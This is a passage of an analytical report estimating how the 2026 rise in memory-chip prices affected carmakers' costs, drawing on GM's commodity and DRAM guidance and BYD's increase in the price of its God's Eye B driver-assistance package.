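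Counterpoint Research notes that "compensation pricing" is common in other memory markets and thinks it probably leaves carmakers exposed to high prices even when a long agreement has secured the volume of memory they need.

Spot prices, which had risen much faster than automotive prices by January 2026, are a poor substitute for the missing contract prices. All About Industries cites a Chinese newspaper's report that the price of one 8-gigabyte Samsung eMMC chip had risen from about $50 to about $100. Even the lower price exceeds Huayuan's estimate for all the memory in a Japanese car, so it can't be what large carmakers normally pay.

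The real increase can also be larger than the formula gives, because new models usually have more memory than the ones they replace. If a car's memory doubles from 16 to 32 gigabytes while the price per gigabyte triples, the memory bill is six times as high, and only part of that increase is due to the shortage. Suppliers may also add their own margin when they pass on the cost of a finished computer.

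### Later estimates

By mid-2026 analysts were publishing estimates that included the higher prices, and carmakers and suppliers did the same in the autumn. The dollar amounts for Nio and Bosch use the exchange rate in Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*.

| Estimate | Date | Cars | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce and others, in Gasgoo | June 2026 | mid-range to high-end | total memory cost up from $40–90 to $90–220 |
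| Omdia, in Consumer Reports | mid-2026 | cars in general | total memory cost of $100–300 |
| Nio | September 2026 | its own | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) added by memory |
| Bosch | November 2026, for 2027 | basic petrol cars to the best-equipped | 2,000–25,000 yuan ($300–3,750) added by memory, circuit boards and capacitors |

The first two estimates fit the formula well. Gasgoo's ranges imply a multiple of 2.3 to 2.4 and an added cost of $50 to $130. Edward Wilford of Omdia, a technology research firm, made the estimate in Consumer Reports. Tripling Huayuan's low figure of $30 gives $90, and quadrupling the high figure of $70 gives $280, which are close to the two ends of Wilford's range. Wilford also mentions an increase of $2,000 to $3,000 per vehicle, but that includes other components and suppliers' markups.

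According to Gasgoo, Deutsche Bank expects memory to raise the selling prices of ordinary cars by $150 to $300 and those of high-end autonomous vehicles by $400 to $600. The range for ordinary cars is close to the $140 to $280 increase that would result if the cost of a car's memory rose from $70 to three to five times that amount, so the bank seems to assume that buyers will pay roughly the whole increase.

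Nio's figure is more than four times the formula's highest result. It is an average across Nio's three brands, which include a small car, Firefly. Li expected costs per car to be 16,000 to 17,000 yuan higher in the second half of 2026 than at the end of 2025, with memory adding about 10,000 and batteries 3,000 to 4,000. His total was close to the third-quarter increase of 16,000 yuan that Nio's finance chief reported on 1 December, up from nearly 14,000 in the second quarter, according to 东方财富网's *蔚来：内存等原材料涨价 Q3单车成本环比又涨2000元* (2026).

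By the same formula, Nio's increase of $1,500 implies that the memory in its average car used to cost $375 at a multiple of five, or $750 at a multiple of three. The $375 figure is believable. The Investor reports Micron's estimate that cars with Level 2+ driver assistance, a more capable form of Level 2, carry more than five times as much memory and storage as an average car. Five times the market-wide average of $84 is about $420. So the formula probably works for Nio too, but $70 is much too low as the earlier memory cost for cars with this much equipment.

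Bosch, the German parts supplier, gives figures for four levels of equipment:

- A petrol car with only basic Level 2 assistance will cost 2,000 to 3,000 yuan more to build in 2027.
- An electric car with some advanced driver assistance and a better cockpit will cost 4,000 to 8,000 yuan more.
- A car with Qualcomm's 8397 cockpit chip and advanced driver assistance will cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan more.
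- A car with the highest specification of both will cost 20,000 to 25,000 yuan more.

The lowest level is hard to explain with memory alone. If memory prices rose to six times their earlier level, an increase of $300 to $450 would mean that a basic petrol car contained $60 to $90 of memory before the rise, two to four times what Bouchaud and S found in the smallest class. Circuit boards and capacitors probably account for much of the increase, and Bosch may expect memory prices to rise further.

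Bosch also has a reason to stress its costs, since it sells to the carmakers that will have to share them, but its overall claim is plausible. Wu Yongqiao, who runs its driving systems business in China, said memory had added about €2 billion ($2.2 billion, as converted by Yicai Global) to the group's costs. If memory now costs five times as much, Bosch would previously have spent about $550 million a year on it, or 7% of TechInsights' total for the car industry. That is reasonable for one of the world's largest parts suppliers, especially as Bosch also makes household appliances.

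### Memory as a share of the car's price

Memory chips are the largest part of a smartphone's component cost but only a small part of a car's. Counterpoint Research therefore judges that even a 300% rise in DRAM costs has no huge effect on the cost of a whole vehicle. This is true of the average new car in the United States, which sells for roughly $50,000. In China, the average new energy car (electric or plug-in hybrid) sold for 154,000 yuan ($23,100) in October 2026, according to Yicai Global. The last column adds a hypothetical small car at 80,000 yuan ($12,000).

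| Added memory cost | US car at $50,000 | Chinese car at $23,100 | Small Chinese car at $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.06% | 0.13% | 0.25% |
| $140 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| $350 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Chips cost about the same whatever the price of the car. An extra $350 is therefore more than four times as large a share of the small Chinese car's price as of the American car's. But the most expensive cars also carry the most memory, which narrows the difference. The difference is widest for cheap cars with advanced driver assistance, which are common in China. New energy cars there sold for an average of 184,000 yuan in 2023, and prices have been falling since.

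Nio can bear higher memory costs more easily than most Chinese makers. Its main brand sold for an average of 406,000 yuan in the second quarter, so 10,000 yuan of extra memory cost was about 2.5% of the price. The same equipment would add 6.5% to the price of a car at the national average. 雷科技's *天神之眼涨价、黄仁勋预警！AI巨头挤爆存储供应链，车企智驾急踩刹车？* (2026) similarly argues that buyers at the top of the market hardly notice a moderate price increase, while those at the bottom may turn to a petrol car.

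Chinese vehicle manufacturers kept only 1.5% of their revenue as profit in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global. That is about 2,300 yuan ($350) on an average-priced car, which equals the top of the formula's range. The two amounts overlap because part of the rise in memory prices had already reduced that margin, but a typical Chinese carmaker still can't absorb several hundred dollars per car for long.

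## What did GM say, and how much of its added cost is memory?

GM can absorb higher memory costs more easily than a typical Chinese carmaker. Its American buyers paid an average of $52,000 per vehicle in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Reuters report by Hall (2026), and its North American business had an EBIT-adjusted margin of 8.6% in the second quarter. That is very roughly $4,500 in profit per vehicle, so even the $350 at the top of the formula's range would be less than a tenth of it. But GM sells millions of vehicles a year, and several other costs rose at the same time as memory.

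### The forecast from January to October

GM grouped DRAM with other costs and forecast how much they would together reduce its profit compared with 2025. It never published a forecast for memory alone.

| 2026 | Forecast of added costs | What the total covered | EBIT-adjusted guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $1–1.5 billion | metals, DRAM, exchange rates | $13–15 billion |
| April | $1.5–2 billion | commodities, logistics, DRAM | $13.5–15.5 billion |
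| July | $1.5–2 billion | commodities, logistics, DRAM | $14–16 billion |
| October | about $2 billion | commodities, logistics, DRAM | $14.5–15.5 billion |

In January, GM had expected a small loss from exchange rates, but by April it expected currencies to have no net effect, according to the transcript in *General Motors Co ($GM) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It also now named logistics as part of the total. The total forecast rose by $500 million even without the exchange rate loss, so the other costs must have risen by more than that. For example, if GM had allowed $100 million for exchange rates in January (it gave no figure), the other costs would have risen by $600 million.

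GM attributed the April increase to commodities and freight. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that the war in Iran, which began in late February, had raised the company's costs because oil prices affect both transport and materials. Transport Topics' *GM Boosts Outlook by $500 Million* (2026) reports that when Jacobson described inflation "across the board" to Bloomberg Television, he pointed to aluminium, steel, transportation and logistics. Memory prices were also climbing steeply that spring and may have contributed, but GM didn't give them as the reason for the higher forecast.

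GM based the new forecast on market prices for future delivery at the time, after subtracting the effect of its hedges, which are deals that fix a price in advance. It was assuming that the conditions of late April would last all year. Its steel contracts also delay part of any price rise. Jacobson said that GM buys about a third of its steel at current market prices, a third on contracts that expire within a year and a third on two-year contracts.

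In July Jacobson repeated the April range without giving a separate amount for DRAM, according to Benzinga's *General Motors Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026). Carscoops reported that he did the same in an interview with Nikkei Asia that week. GM may have a commercial reason for not giving a DRAM figure, since publishing one would help chipmakers and rivals work out what GM pays.

The July call did add information about timing. GM had borne about $600 million of commodity costs in the first half of the year, which left $900 million to $1.4 billion for the second half if the $600 million covered the whole group. Jacobson said the second half would be worse because higher commodity prices would affect both quarters instead of only one, and because some of the DRAM inflation was "backloaded", meaning it would come later in the year. This fits the delay that older contracts and stockpiled chips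 cause.

In his prepared remarks, Jacobson listed "a slightly better commodity outlook" among the reasons for raising GM's profit guidance. When Dan Levy, an analyst at Barclays, asked why the guidance hadn't gone up by more given all the good news, Jacobson clarified that GM was not projecting lower commodity prices for the second half. Prices had risen further after the April call and then eased a little, which put them back in line with the April forecast.

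Barra's letters to shareholders say little about memory. *Q1 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (Barra, 2026) attributes April's higher profit guidance to a tariff adjustment and mentions neither DRAM nor metals. *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (Barra, 2026) describes customer demand as strong and pricing as "consistent". Both letters mention commodity costs only in the standard legal warning at the end.

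The easing that Jacobson had seen in July was over by October. Steel, aluminium and logistics costs had risen sharply over the previous two months, according to KSL. Copper was at a record price and hot-rolled coil, the basic form of sheet steel, was at a four-year high, according to a summary of the call in AlphaSense's *General Motors Co Earnings* (2026). Spot prices for both were 10% to 15% higher than in July and about 50% above their 2025 average. GM said the whole group of costs had reduced third-quarter profit by about $700 million. If the first-half figure of $600 million covers the same items, about $700 million was left for the fourth quarter.

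### The warning about 2027

In October GM also warned that commodity costs could reduce its 2027 profit by roughly $2 billion if they stayed at recent levels. AlphaSense attributes $1 billion to $1.5 billion of that to the most recent price increases and the rest to costs already in the system.

Part of the 2027 increase would happen even if prices stopped rising, because a price increase late in 2026 affects only part of that year but all of 2027. Suppose steel becomes more expensive in October 2026 and adds $100 million a quarter to GM's costs. GM would pay $100 million more in 2026 and $400 million more in 2027, so its costs would rise by $300 million from one year to the next without another increase in steel prices.

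GM's figures are consistent with this. If its costs ran $700 million a quarter above their 2025 level throughout 2027, they would be $2.8 billion higher than in 2025, which is $800 million more than the $2 billion increase in 2026. Adding the $1 billion to $1.5 billion from the latest price increases gives $1.8 billion to $2.3 billion, close to GM's total. If GM measured both years the same way, its 2027 costs would be about $4 billion above those of 2025.

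It isn't clear how much of the 2027 warning concerns memory, if any. The prices GM cited were for copper and steel. In July, Emmanuel Rosner of Wolfe Research had asked Jacobson about further DRAM inflation in 2027, and Jacobson said GM hadn't quantified it but expected some inflationary pressure. Since some of the memory cost arrived late in 2026, GM will probably pay more for memory in 2027 than in 2026 even if chip prices level off.

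GM still expected 2027 to be a better year than 2026 if demand held up and commodity and logistics costs moderated. But its shares fell by about 5% on the morning of the announcement. KSL also mentions profit guidance below analysts' expectations and a forecast of fewer truck deliveries, so costs weren't the only reason for the fall.

### Tariffs, savings and higher profit guidance

GM repeated its cost forecast in July but could still raise its profit guidance because other parts of the business were improving by more than costs were rising. These are the main changes GM expected in 2026 compared with 2025, including its October updates.

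| Item | Effect on 2026 profit |
|---|---|
| Commodities, logistics and DRAM | about $2 billion lower |
| Moving production to the United States, supply chain and software | $1–1.5 billion lower |
| Tariffs | little change |
| Smaller losses on electric vehicles | $1–1.5 billion higher |
| Warranty repairs | $1–1.5 billion higher, probably near the top |
| Looser emissions rules | $0.5–0.75 billion higher |
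| North American prices | roughly $0.8 billion higher |

The price figure is calculated from GM's reported profits and margins. These imply North American revenue of about $118 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which suggests nearly $160 billion for the year. A 0.5% price rise on that amount adds $0.8 billion. With that included, the gains in the table total $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, compared with $3 billion to $3.5 billion of extra costs.

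Tariffs were GM's largest outside cost. In July GM forecast gross tariff costs of $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion for 2026, and in October it expected the low end of that range. This is the entire tariff bill, and it was about the same as in 2025. The $2 billion for commodities, logistics and DRAM excludes tariffs and counts only the increase in those costs from 2025. So GM spent more on tariffs than it lost to commodity inflation, but tariffs changed its profit much less from one year to the next.

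GM raised its profit guidance in April because of a tariff refund. The US Supreme Court had struck down some of President Trump's 2025 tariffs in February, so GM recorded an expected refund of $500 million and raised its guidance by the same amount. The refund was unrelated to materials or memory, so GM was also saying that it could absorb another $500 million of commodity and freight costs without lowering its forecast for the rest of the business.

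Asked how, Jacobson said GM had earned more than it expected in the first quarter and could cut spending elsewhere. He gave deferred hiring as an example of an easy first step. He did not mention higher car prices, and the price forecast stayed the same that day. So at least in April, GM planned to cover the extra cost itself.

GM narrowed its profit guidance in October but kept the midpoint at $15 billion. Over the year, that midpoint rose by $1 billion, while GM's forecast of added costs rose by about $750 million.

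### An estimate of the memory cost

GM's added memory cost in 2026 is roughly the added cost per car multiplied by the number of vehicles it sells to dealers that year. Each million vehicles adds between $30 million and $350 million.

GM sold 626,429 vehicles in the United States in the first quarter, according to Oninvest's *GM beats earnings forecast by 45%* (2026), and 714,896 in the second, according to WardsAuto (2026). AlphaSense gives more than 670,000 for the third. At that rate, GM would sell about 2.7 million in the year. These figures count sales to customers, but GM must have been supplying dealers at nearly the same rate, because American dealers' stock of GM vehicles barely changed, from 516,000 at the end of March to 511,000 at the end of June.

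The worldwide total is higher because GM also sells in places such as Canada, Mexico, South America and the Middle East. Dividing its North American revenue by the average American price gives about three million vehicles for that region, so a worldwide total of three to four million seems reasonable. This total excludes cars made by GM's joint ventures in China, whose costs affect GM only through its share of their profits.

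| Vehicles sold to dealers | At $30 each | At $140 each | At $350 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $30 million | $140 million | $350 million |
| 3 million | $90 million | $420 million | $1.05 billion |
| 4 million | $120 million | $560 million | $1.4 billion |

Memory could therefore account for about 5% to 70% of GM's $2 billion. The range is this wide partly because Huayuan's estimates are for Japanese and Chinese cars, and nobody has published a similar figure for GM. Those estimates may also include flash memory, while GM names only DRAM.

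GM's vehicles might contain more memory than these estimates suggest. The figure of about $84 per car was a worldwide average, and GM sells many large pickups and sport utility vehicles, which tend to have big screens. But GM installs the expensive hardware for Super Cruise, its hands-free driver assistance system for motorways and other major roads, only in vehicles sold with the feature. In April, Jacobson contrasted this with competitors that put the hardware in every vehicle and bear the cost. GM's average vehicle is probably closer in memory content to a well-equipped Chinese family car than to a Nio.

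The high end of the range looks unlikely for 2026. GM would have had to pay six times the old price for memory all year, when the average carmaker seems to have been paying two to three times the old price by early summer. GM had also had long-term relationships with Micron and Samsung since 2022, which make it hard to believe that it was paying spot prices. Barra wouldn't disclose the prices when Mark Delaney of Goldman Sachs asked about them in July, so these agreements may have secured supply without fixing the cost.

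The cost of metals is another reason to doubt the high end. If memory accounted for $1.4 billion of the $2 billion, only $600 million would remain for steel, aluminium, copper and freight. Suppose a vehicle contains a tonne of steel that used to cost $900. A 50% price rise would add $450, or $150 if it affected only the third of its steel that GM buys at spot prices. Across 3.5 million vehicles, the $150 comes to $525 million. This overstates the added cost of spot purchases, because steel was not 50% more expensive all year, but it leaves out contracts that expired during the year and every other metal.

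Jacobson's wording in July may set a tighter limit. He said GM had realised about $600 million "in commodity costs" in the first half. If he meant only commodities, without logistics or DRAM, and those costs were at least as high in the second half, they would come to $1.2 billion or more for the year. That would leave at most about $800 million for freight and memory together. But this limit doesn't apply if he was using "commodity costs" as shorthand for the whole group, as GM's October slides do, according to EconoTimes.

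More likely, each vehicle contains $70 to $84 of memory at the old price, and the new price is two to three times as high. The added cost would then be $70 to $168 per vehicle, or roughly $250 million to $600 million for 3.5 million vehicles, if GM paid the higher price all year. The word "backloaded" suggests that at least some of the increase affected only the second half. If all of it did, the added cost would be $125 million to $300 million.

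Based on these figures, memory probably added between $125 million and $600 million to GM's costs in 2026, or 6% to 30% of the $2 billion. The figure could be higher if GM's vehicles contain much more memory than the average car, or if its contracts let chipmakers raise prices quickly. Even so, metals and freight very likely made up the larger part. Spread over 3.5 million vehicles, the full $2 billion is about $570 per vehicle, of which memory accounts for about $35 to $170.

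### Did GM raise car prices because of memory?

Most of GM's price gain in 2026 came from decisions it made before memory became a serious cost. In April it expected North American prices to be between flat and 0.5% higher for the year, and its July forecast was at the top of that range. Both forecasts reflected price increases GM made in 2025. Those increases were more likely a response to new US tariffs, which first hit GM's profits that year, than to the memory shortage, which began late in the year.

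The timing of the gain supports this. GM earned $600 million more from pricing in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, about 0.8% of its North American revenue. If the full-year gain is roughly $800 million, only about $200 million will come in the second half. If GM were raising prices to cover memory costs, the second-half gain would probably be larger than the first, since those costs were growing. Jacobson explained the slowdown as "just the calendar".

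Morningstar's *GM Earnings* (2026) attributes $700 million of the second quarter's profit growth to pricing, more than Jacobson gave for the whole first half. Both figures can be right if first-quarter prices were slightly lower than a year earlier, or if Morningstar included markets outside North America.

Carscoops wrongly gives the rise as 0.3%. It also reports that GM had earlier expected prices to stay flat or fall by 0.3%, but Jacobson's earlier forecast did not allow for a fall. Carscoops says that "chipflation", which it presents as GM's own word, was part of the reason for the change in forecast. Nobody used the word on the July call, but Carscoops was summarising the Nikkei Asia interview, so GM may have used it there, perhaps about costs in general. Jacobson's explanation on the call is more detailed and fits the dates better.

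Chip costs could still have had some influence. Moving from the middle of the old price range to the top adds about a quarter of a percent, or $130 on a $52,000 vehicle, which is close to the $140 that memory adds if its cost rises from $70 to $210. But GM also had strong demand for its trucks and few vehicles in stock early in the year, and either could have kept prices up without any change in costs.

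A carmaker can also pass on costs by offering smaller discounts without changing the list price. There is little sign that GM did this in response to memory prices. Its discounts and other incentives, measured as a share of list prices, were more than two percentage points below the industry average in the first quarter and 1.5 to 2 points below it for the first half, so the gap, if anything, narrowed slightly. In April, Jacobson said that the company had not added significant price increases, according to Transport Topics.

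The 0.5% forecast is meant to measure changes in price alone, so it doesn't conflict with Hall's report that the average price rose by about 3% in the first quarter. An average price also rises when customers choose larger or better-equipped vehicles, even if every model costs the same as before. GM's mix of vehicles had changed because it stopped selling the Chevrolet Malibu, one of its cheaper cars, and its electric vehicle sales fell.

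GM's next opportunity to raise prices is the new generation of the Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra pickups, which it planned to begin delivering to showrooms in December 2026. In July Jacobson said that GM adds features with each new model and would look for chances to charge more, but the company had not yet said what the trucks would cost. GM plans to make Super Cruise standard on the most expensive versions and optional on most others, which it expects will put the system in about 160,000 more vehicles. The new trucks will probably need more memory than the ones they replace. If GM charges more for them, the increase will cover both new equipment and higher component costs, so it will be difficult to tell how much of it is due to memory.

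## What did BYD raise, and do memory costs explain it?

BYD's explanation is easier to test than GM's because BYD tied its increase to a single product, while GM's memory costs are included in a larger total. On 28 April 2026, BYD announced that it would raise the price of its optional God's Eye B package from 9,900 yuan to 12,000 on 1 May. The increase applied to some models of its Dynasty, Ocean and Fang Cheng Bao brands, and customers who paid a deposit by 30 April kept the old price, according to Gasgoo. The cars' list prices stayed the same.

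BYD gave one reason, the rising worldwide cost of what Gasgoo translates as "memory hardware" and Internet Info Agency (2026) as "storage hardware". The Chinese word 存储 can mean either memory or storage, so BYD probably meant both DRAM and flash.

All but one of the reports give the old price as 9,900 yuan, which makes the increase 21.2%. One syndicated Reuters text gives it as 9,000 yuan, which would make the increase 33%.

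The extra 2,100 yuan is about $307 at the exchange rate Caixin used in April. Chinese retail prices include a 13% sales tax, so BYD keeps about 1,858 yuan of the 2,100, or $272. Chip prices exclude the tax, so $272 is the right amount to compare with memory costs.

### The three versions of God's Eye

BYD sells God's Eye in three versions. The table combines details from Gasgoo, Internet Info Agency and The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

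| Version | Sensors | Processor | What it adds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (DiPilot 100) | 12 cameras, 5 radars | Nvidia or Horizon | motorway navigation | standard on cheaper models such as the Seagull and Qin L |
| B (DiPilot 300) | as C, plus one lidar | one Nvidia Orin-X | city-street navigation | larger models such as the Han L and Tang L, optional on some cheaper ones |
| A (DiPilot 600) | three lidars | two Nvidia Orin-X | navigation in all settings, advanced parking | BYD's luxury brand, Yangwang |

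With version C, the car can follow a planned route on motorways while the driver supervises. Version B extends this to city streets, where its lidar helps when a camera image is ambiguous, for example at night. A single Orin-X processor combines the lidar, camera and radar data and plans the car's path. NVIDIA says the chip can perform up to 254 trillion simple operations a second.

### Free driver assistance since 2025

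In February 2025 BYD began to include driver assistance in more than 20 models at no extra charge. Lim (2025) reported in *BYD expands 'God's Eye' intelligent driving into its entry level cars* that BYD had until then offered the feature only in cars costing more than $30,000. The cheapest car to get it was the Seagull, at 69,800 yuan ($9,555). BYD's founder, Wang Chuanfu, compared driver assistance to seatbelts and airbags, which every car has. Investors expected a new price war, and the next day shares in the rival carmakers Li Auto, XPeng and Geely fell by 6% to 10%.

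In May 2026, BYD raised only the price of upgrading from motorway to city driver assistance. Version C remained standard, so that policy continued.

That step matters most on small cars. BYD was extending lidar to the Seagull in 2026, according to The Next Web's *BYD has built China’s first 4nm driving chip*. The package used to add 14% to the Seagull's 2025 list price and now adds 17%. 雷科技 argued in June that the Seagull was good value without the package but looked less competitive with it against cars such as the Geely Xingyuan and Leapmotor A10. So the increase worked against the idea of city driving assistance for everyone, even though BYD kept the free version.

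Cars with version C also contain memory, so they became more expensive to build. If BYD had been considering only memory costs, it could have raised the price of every car by a smaller amount.

### How much more does the memory cost?

The amount of memory in BYD's computer is uncertain. Gasgoo's range for the Orin-X was 16 to 64 gigabytes of DRAM, and two similar computers point to 32:

- NVIDIA's own development computer with one Orin-X has 32 gigabytes of LPDDR5 and 256 gigabytes of UFS flash.
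- TechInsights' *Deep Dive Teardown of the NIO Adam Supercomputer P0211450AH Automotive* found 128 gigabytes of LPDDR5 in the computer of a Nio ET5, which has four Nvidia processors. That is also 32 gigabytes per processor.

BYD runs different software and may have chosen a different amount, but 32 gigabytes is a sensible middle estimate.

Before the shortage, 32 gigabytes of LPDDR5 for an Orin computer cost about $50 to $60, or $1.56 to $1.88 per gigabyte, according to 42how, a site about car technology. 42how mentions ChatGPT as a recent influence on demand, so the estimate probably dates from 2023, when memory was unusually cheap.

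If 42how's price had risen by the 70% that S&P Global estimated for automotive LPDDR4 over the year to January, it would have reached $2.65 to $3.19 per gigabyte. That is consistent with a later figure from Yu Kai, chief executive of the driving chip company Horizon Robotics, who said in November 2026 that memory had cost about $3 per gigabyte at the start of the year, according to Yicai.

The added cost then depends on how far BYD's purchase price had risen by May.

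| Price compared with before the shortage | Added cost, 16 GB | Added cost, 32 GB | Added cost, 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $25–30 | $50–60 | $100–120 |
| 3 times | $50–60 | $100–120 | $200–240 |
| 6 times | $125–150 | $250–300 | $500–600 |

BYD's $272 falls within the range for 32 gigabytes of memory at six times the old price. Huang, in *China's BYD Hikes Driver-Assist System Prices Amid Rising Memory Costs*, cites TrendForce figures showing that the spot price of automotive DDR5 rose by about 300% from September to January and by another 50% to 70% by late April. That put the late-April price at about 6 to 6.8 times the September price.

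But a company that builds millions of cars a year probably doesn't buy most of its memory on the spot market. Judging by Micron's accounts, the average carmaker was paying two to three times the old price by early summer. At those prices, 32 gigabytes would have added $50 to $120 to the cost of a car, or 18% to 44% of BYD's increase.

BYD may have paid more than the average carmaker. Wu Yongqiao of Bosch said that Samsung, Micron and CXMT quoted the same prices for automotive memory worldwide and that nobody could negotiate, according to Yicai. An employee of Ingenic Semiconductor, a Beijing company that sells automotive DRAM, also told Huang that prices were not negotiable. These remarks don't cover chips that BYD had already bought or ordered at a fixed price. But if BYD's contracts had expired just before May, it could have paid close to the spot price on new orders.

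Other published multiples don't settle the matter. In July, 虎嗅网's *存储芯片涨价导致车企成本压力激增，每台车成本增加500-3000元* (2026) put the June price of automotive DDR5 at at least six times its level of the previous September. It relied partly on the CCTV report of a 180% rise in three months. But in March, Internet Info Agency had already reported a 180% rise in overall DRAM prices since the second half of 2025, so CCTV may have attached an older figure to later months.

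### Only part of the memory belongs to the package

The table may also count too much memory. A car without God's Eye B still has version C's standard driving computer, so the package adds only the difference in memory between the two. 虎嗅网 says that basic Level 2 assistance needs at least 8 to 12 gigabytes. If C has that much and B replaces its computer with one that has 32 gigabytes, the package adds only 20 to 24 gigabytes.

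Those gigabytes would have cost about $31 to $90 more at two to three times the old price. At the spot multiples, they would have cost $156 to $261 more, still a little less than the $272 BYD gained.

Flash costs narrow the gap slightly. 虎嗅网 puts the first-quarter rise in NAND contract prices at 55% to 60%. If the package contained flash that used to cost $30 (a made-up figure), that rise would have added $17 or $18. This would change the result little unless BYD uses far more flash than NVIDIA's development computer.

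Estimates of the added memory cost for a whole car are consistent with an increase of this size but can't confirm it. Internet Info Agency put the cost at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per new energy car in March, and 虎嗅网 put it at 500 to 3,000 yuan in July. BYD's 1,858 yuan is near the middle of both ranges, but the estimates also include memory in screens and other systems, which customers get even without the package.

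Some much larger figures for memory capacity probably describe a different kind of car. *AI抢走内存产能，汽车芯片暴涨180%，中国新能源车开始集体涨价* (李佳, 2026) relays an estimate of more than 300 gigabytes for a car with city navigation and an onboard large language model. That is close to Micron's figure for Level 4 cars and hard to believe for a package with one Orin-X.

### Memory prices after May

Memory kept getting more expensive after BYD raised its price. Yu said in November that a gigabyte cost at least $16, up from $3 in January, and that Samsung had mentioned $28 for 2027. He did not say what type of memory he meant or whether these were contract prices. But Horizon supplies chips for God's Eye C, so he probably knows what carmakers pay.

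A rise from $3 to $16 per gigabyte adds $416 to the cost of 32 gigabytes. BYD's extra $272 would cover about 65% of that. For the 20 to 24 gigabytes that B may add to C, the same rise adds $260 to $312, a range that includes BYD's $272 increase.

The increase therefore looks too large for the memory BYD was probably using in May, but about right, or too small, for what it would buy later in the year. BYD had good reason to expect memory costs to rise. When it announced the increase, TrendForce was already forecasting another steep rise in DRAM contract prices for the second quarter, as Caixin noted. A carmaker can't change the price of an option every month without annoying customers, so it makes sense to set a price that will cover costs for a while.

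The cost of the lidar in the package has also changed. The car blog 逆光狐狸 wrote in October that BYD had cut the cost of a lidar from more than 10,000 yuan in earlier years to between 2,000 and 3,000. The blog gives no source for the figures and doesn't say when the cost fell. If some of the saving came after BYD set the 9,900-yuan price, it offset part of the increase in memory costs, and BYD kept that saving while passing the increase on to buyers.

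### Was BYD repairing its profits?

BYD had another reason to want to charge each customer more. In the first quarter of 2026, its sales fell by 30% and its net profit by 55.4%, according to Caixin. The Next Web reported eight consecutive months of falling sales. The blogger 踏歌行 accepted that memory had become more expensive but argued that BYD was also trying to raise its profit per car and move away from competing on price. The post includes no evidence from inside BYD, but the company's results make the idea worth testing.

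Profit did recover after the increase took effect. The second-quarter figures below come from subtracting the first and third quarters from BYD's nine-month totals.

| 2026 | Cars sold | Revenue, billion yuan | Net profit, billion yuan | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | about 700,000 | 150.2 | 4.1 | 2.7% |
| Second quarter | about 1.11 million | 194.6 | 8.2 | 4.2% |
| Third quarter | 1.32 million | 221.5 | 10.0 | 4.5% |

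BYD's third-quarter profit was 28% higher than a year earlier, but analysts had expected more, according to dpa-AFX's *Chinesischer Elektroautobauer BYD macht weniger Gewinn als gedacht* (2026).

The package can't have produced much of this recovery. BYD's first-quarter profit was about 5.1 billion yuan lower than a year earlier. At 1,858 yuan each, 2.7 million packages would have had to sell at the new price to make up the difference, even if the memory in them had cost BYD nothing extra. BYD sold only about 1.8 million cars in China in the first nine months of the year, and many of those did not have the package.

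Exports are a better explanation. In the first nine months, BYD's overseas sales rose by 91.9% to 1.34 million cars while its sales in China fell by about 30%, according to 金融界, a Chinese financial site. The overseas share of its sales rose from about 21% to 42.7%. 踏歌行 says BYD earns much more on cars it sells abroad. If so, the shift to exports alone would raise its average profit per car.

葛 (2026) calculated in *比亚迪Q3归属净利润录得100.19亿元，同比增长28.08%* that BYD's gross margin rose from 17.87% to 18.52% over the same nine months. Memory was becoming more expensive at the time, so BYD was finding savings or better prices elsewhere. The improvement is worth about 3.7 billion yuan, equal to the extra revenue from two million packages, so it too must come mainly from other parts of the business.

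BYD blamed the 4.2% fall in its nine-month net profit on high research spending and exchange-rate losses, and did not mention memory. It also told 李星 (2026), for *营收超5663亿元！比亚迪前三季度净利润约223.45亿元，海外市场销量同比增长91%*, that the fall had nothing to do with the profitability of its main business. The exchange-rate losses were real, and were the main reason BYD had financial costs of 7.4 billion yuan, compared with a gain of 2.9 billion a year earlier. But BYD's reported research expense fell by 17%, so it can't explain the fall in profit. Memory was probably a noticeable cost for BYD but not one of the largest influences on its results.

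Weak demand doesn't explain a higher price very well either, because a company that can't find enough buyers usually offers discounts. BYD could still gain from charging more if people who want city navigation are less sensitive to price than other customers. Raising the price of an option also lets BYD keep its advertised car prices the same.

Wang has given a different explanation for the poor sales of the first five months. He said that BYD could not make enough of its second-generation Blade battery and that the year's sales depended on battery output, according to 李星. If so, BYD had little to lose from a higher option price, because it could sell the cars it could build anyway. But retail sales across the Chinese car market fell 22.3% in the first ten months, according to Yicai, so a battery shortage is unlikely to fully explain BYD's poor sales.

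### What would separate the two explanations

The most useful evidence would be how much memory God's Eye B has and what BYD paid for it before and after May. If BYD was already paying around $10 to $11.50 per gigabyte, 32 gigabytes would account for the whole increase. The lower figure is based on 42how's old price and the higher on Yu's January price. At $5 per gigabyte, memory would account for less than half, and the rest would be profit or a reserve against later increases.

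A second test is whether BYD lowers the price when memory gets cheaper. If the increase was only meant to cover costs, competition should push the package back towards 9,900 yuan once BYD's contracts reflect lower memory prices. If BYD keeps the price at 12,000 yuan long after that, profit was probably part of the motive from the start. A third test is whether BYD raised the prices of options that contain no memory at around the same time, since memory costs could not explain those increases.

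For now, memory costs explain BYD's price increase better than a desire for higher margins does. Memory prices had risen enough by May to justify some increase, and they later rose enough to justify most or all of it. The margin motive may have influenced the size and timing, and probably helps explain why BYD charged for an option instead of spreading the cost over every car.

### The package since May

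In June, 李佳 reported that state television had found a Beijing dealership charging 12,000 yuan instead of 9,900 for a driver assistance package on several models. The report does not name the brand, but the prices and dates match BYD's.

BYD does not appear to have raised the price again. On 18 August 智行汽车, a car blog, still put the package at about 12,000 yuan, and 逆光狐狸 gave the same price on 26 October. Memory had been getting more expensive for months by then. If the price BYD paid for memory followed the market, its profit on each package shrank over the summer, which would be surprising if BYD had raised the price mainly to increase its margins. But BYD may have had contracts that protected it from rising memory prices.

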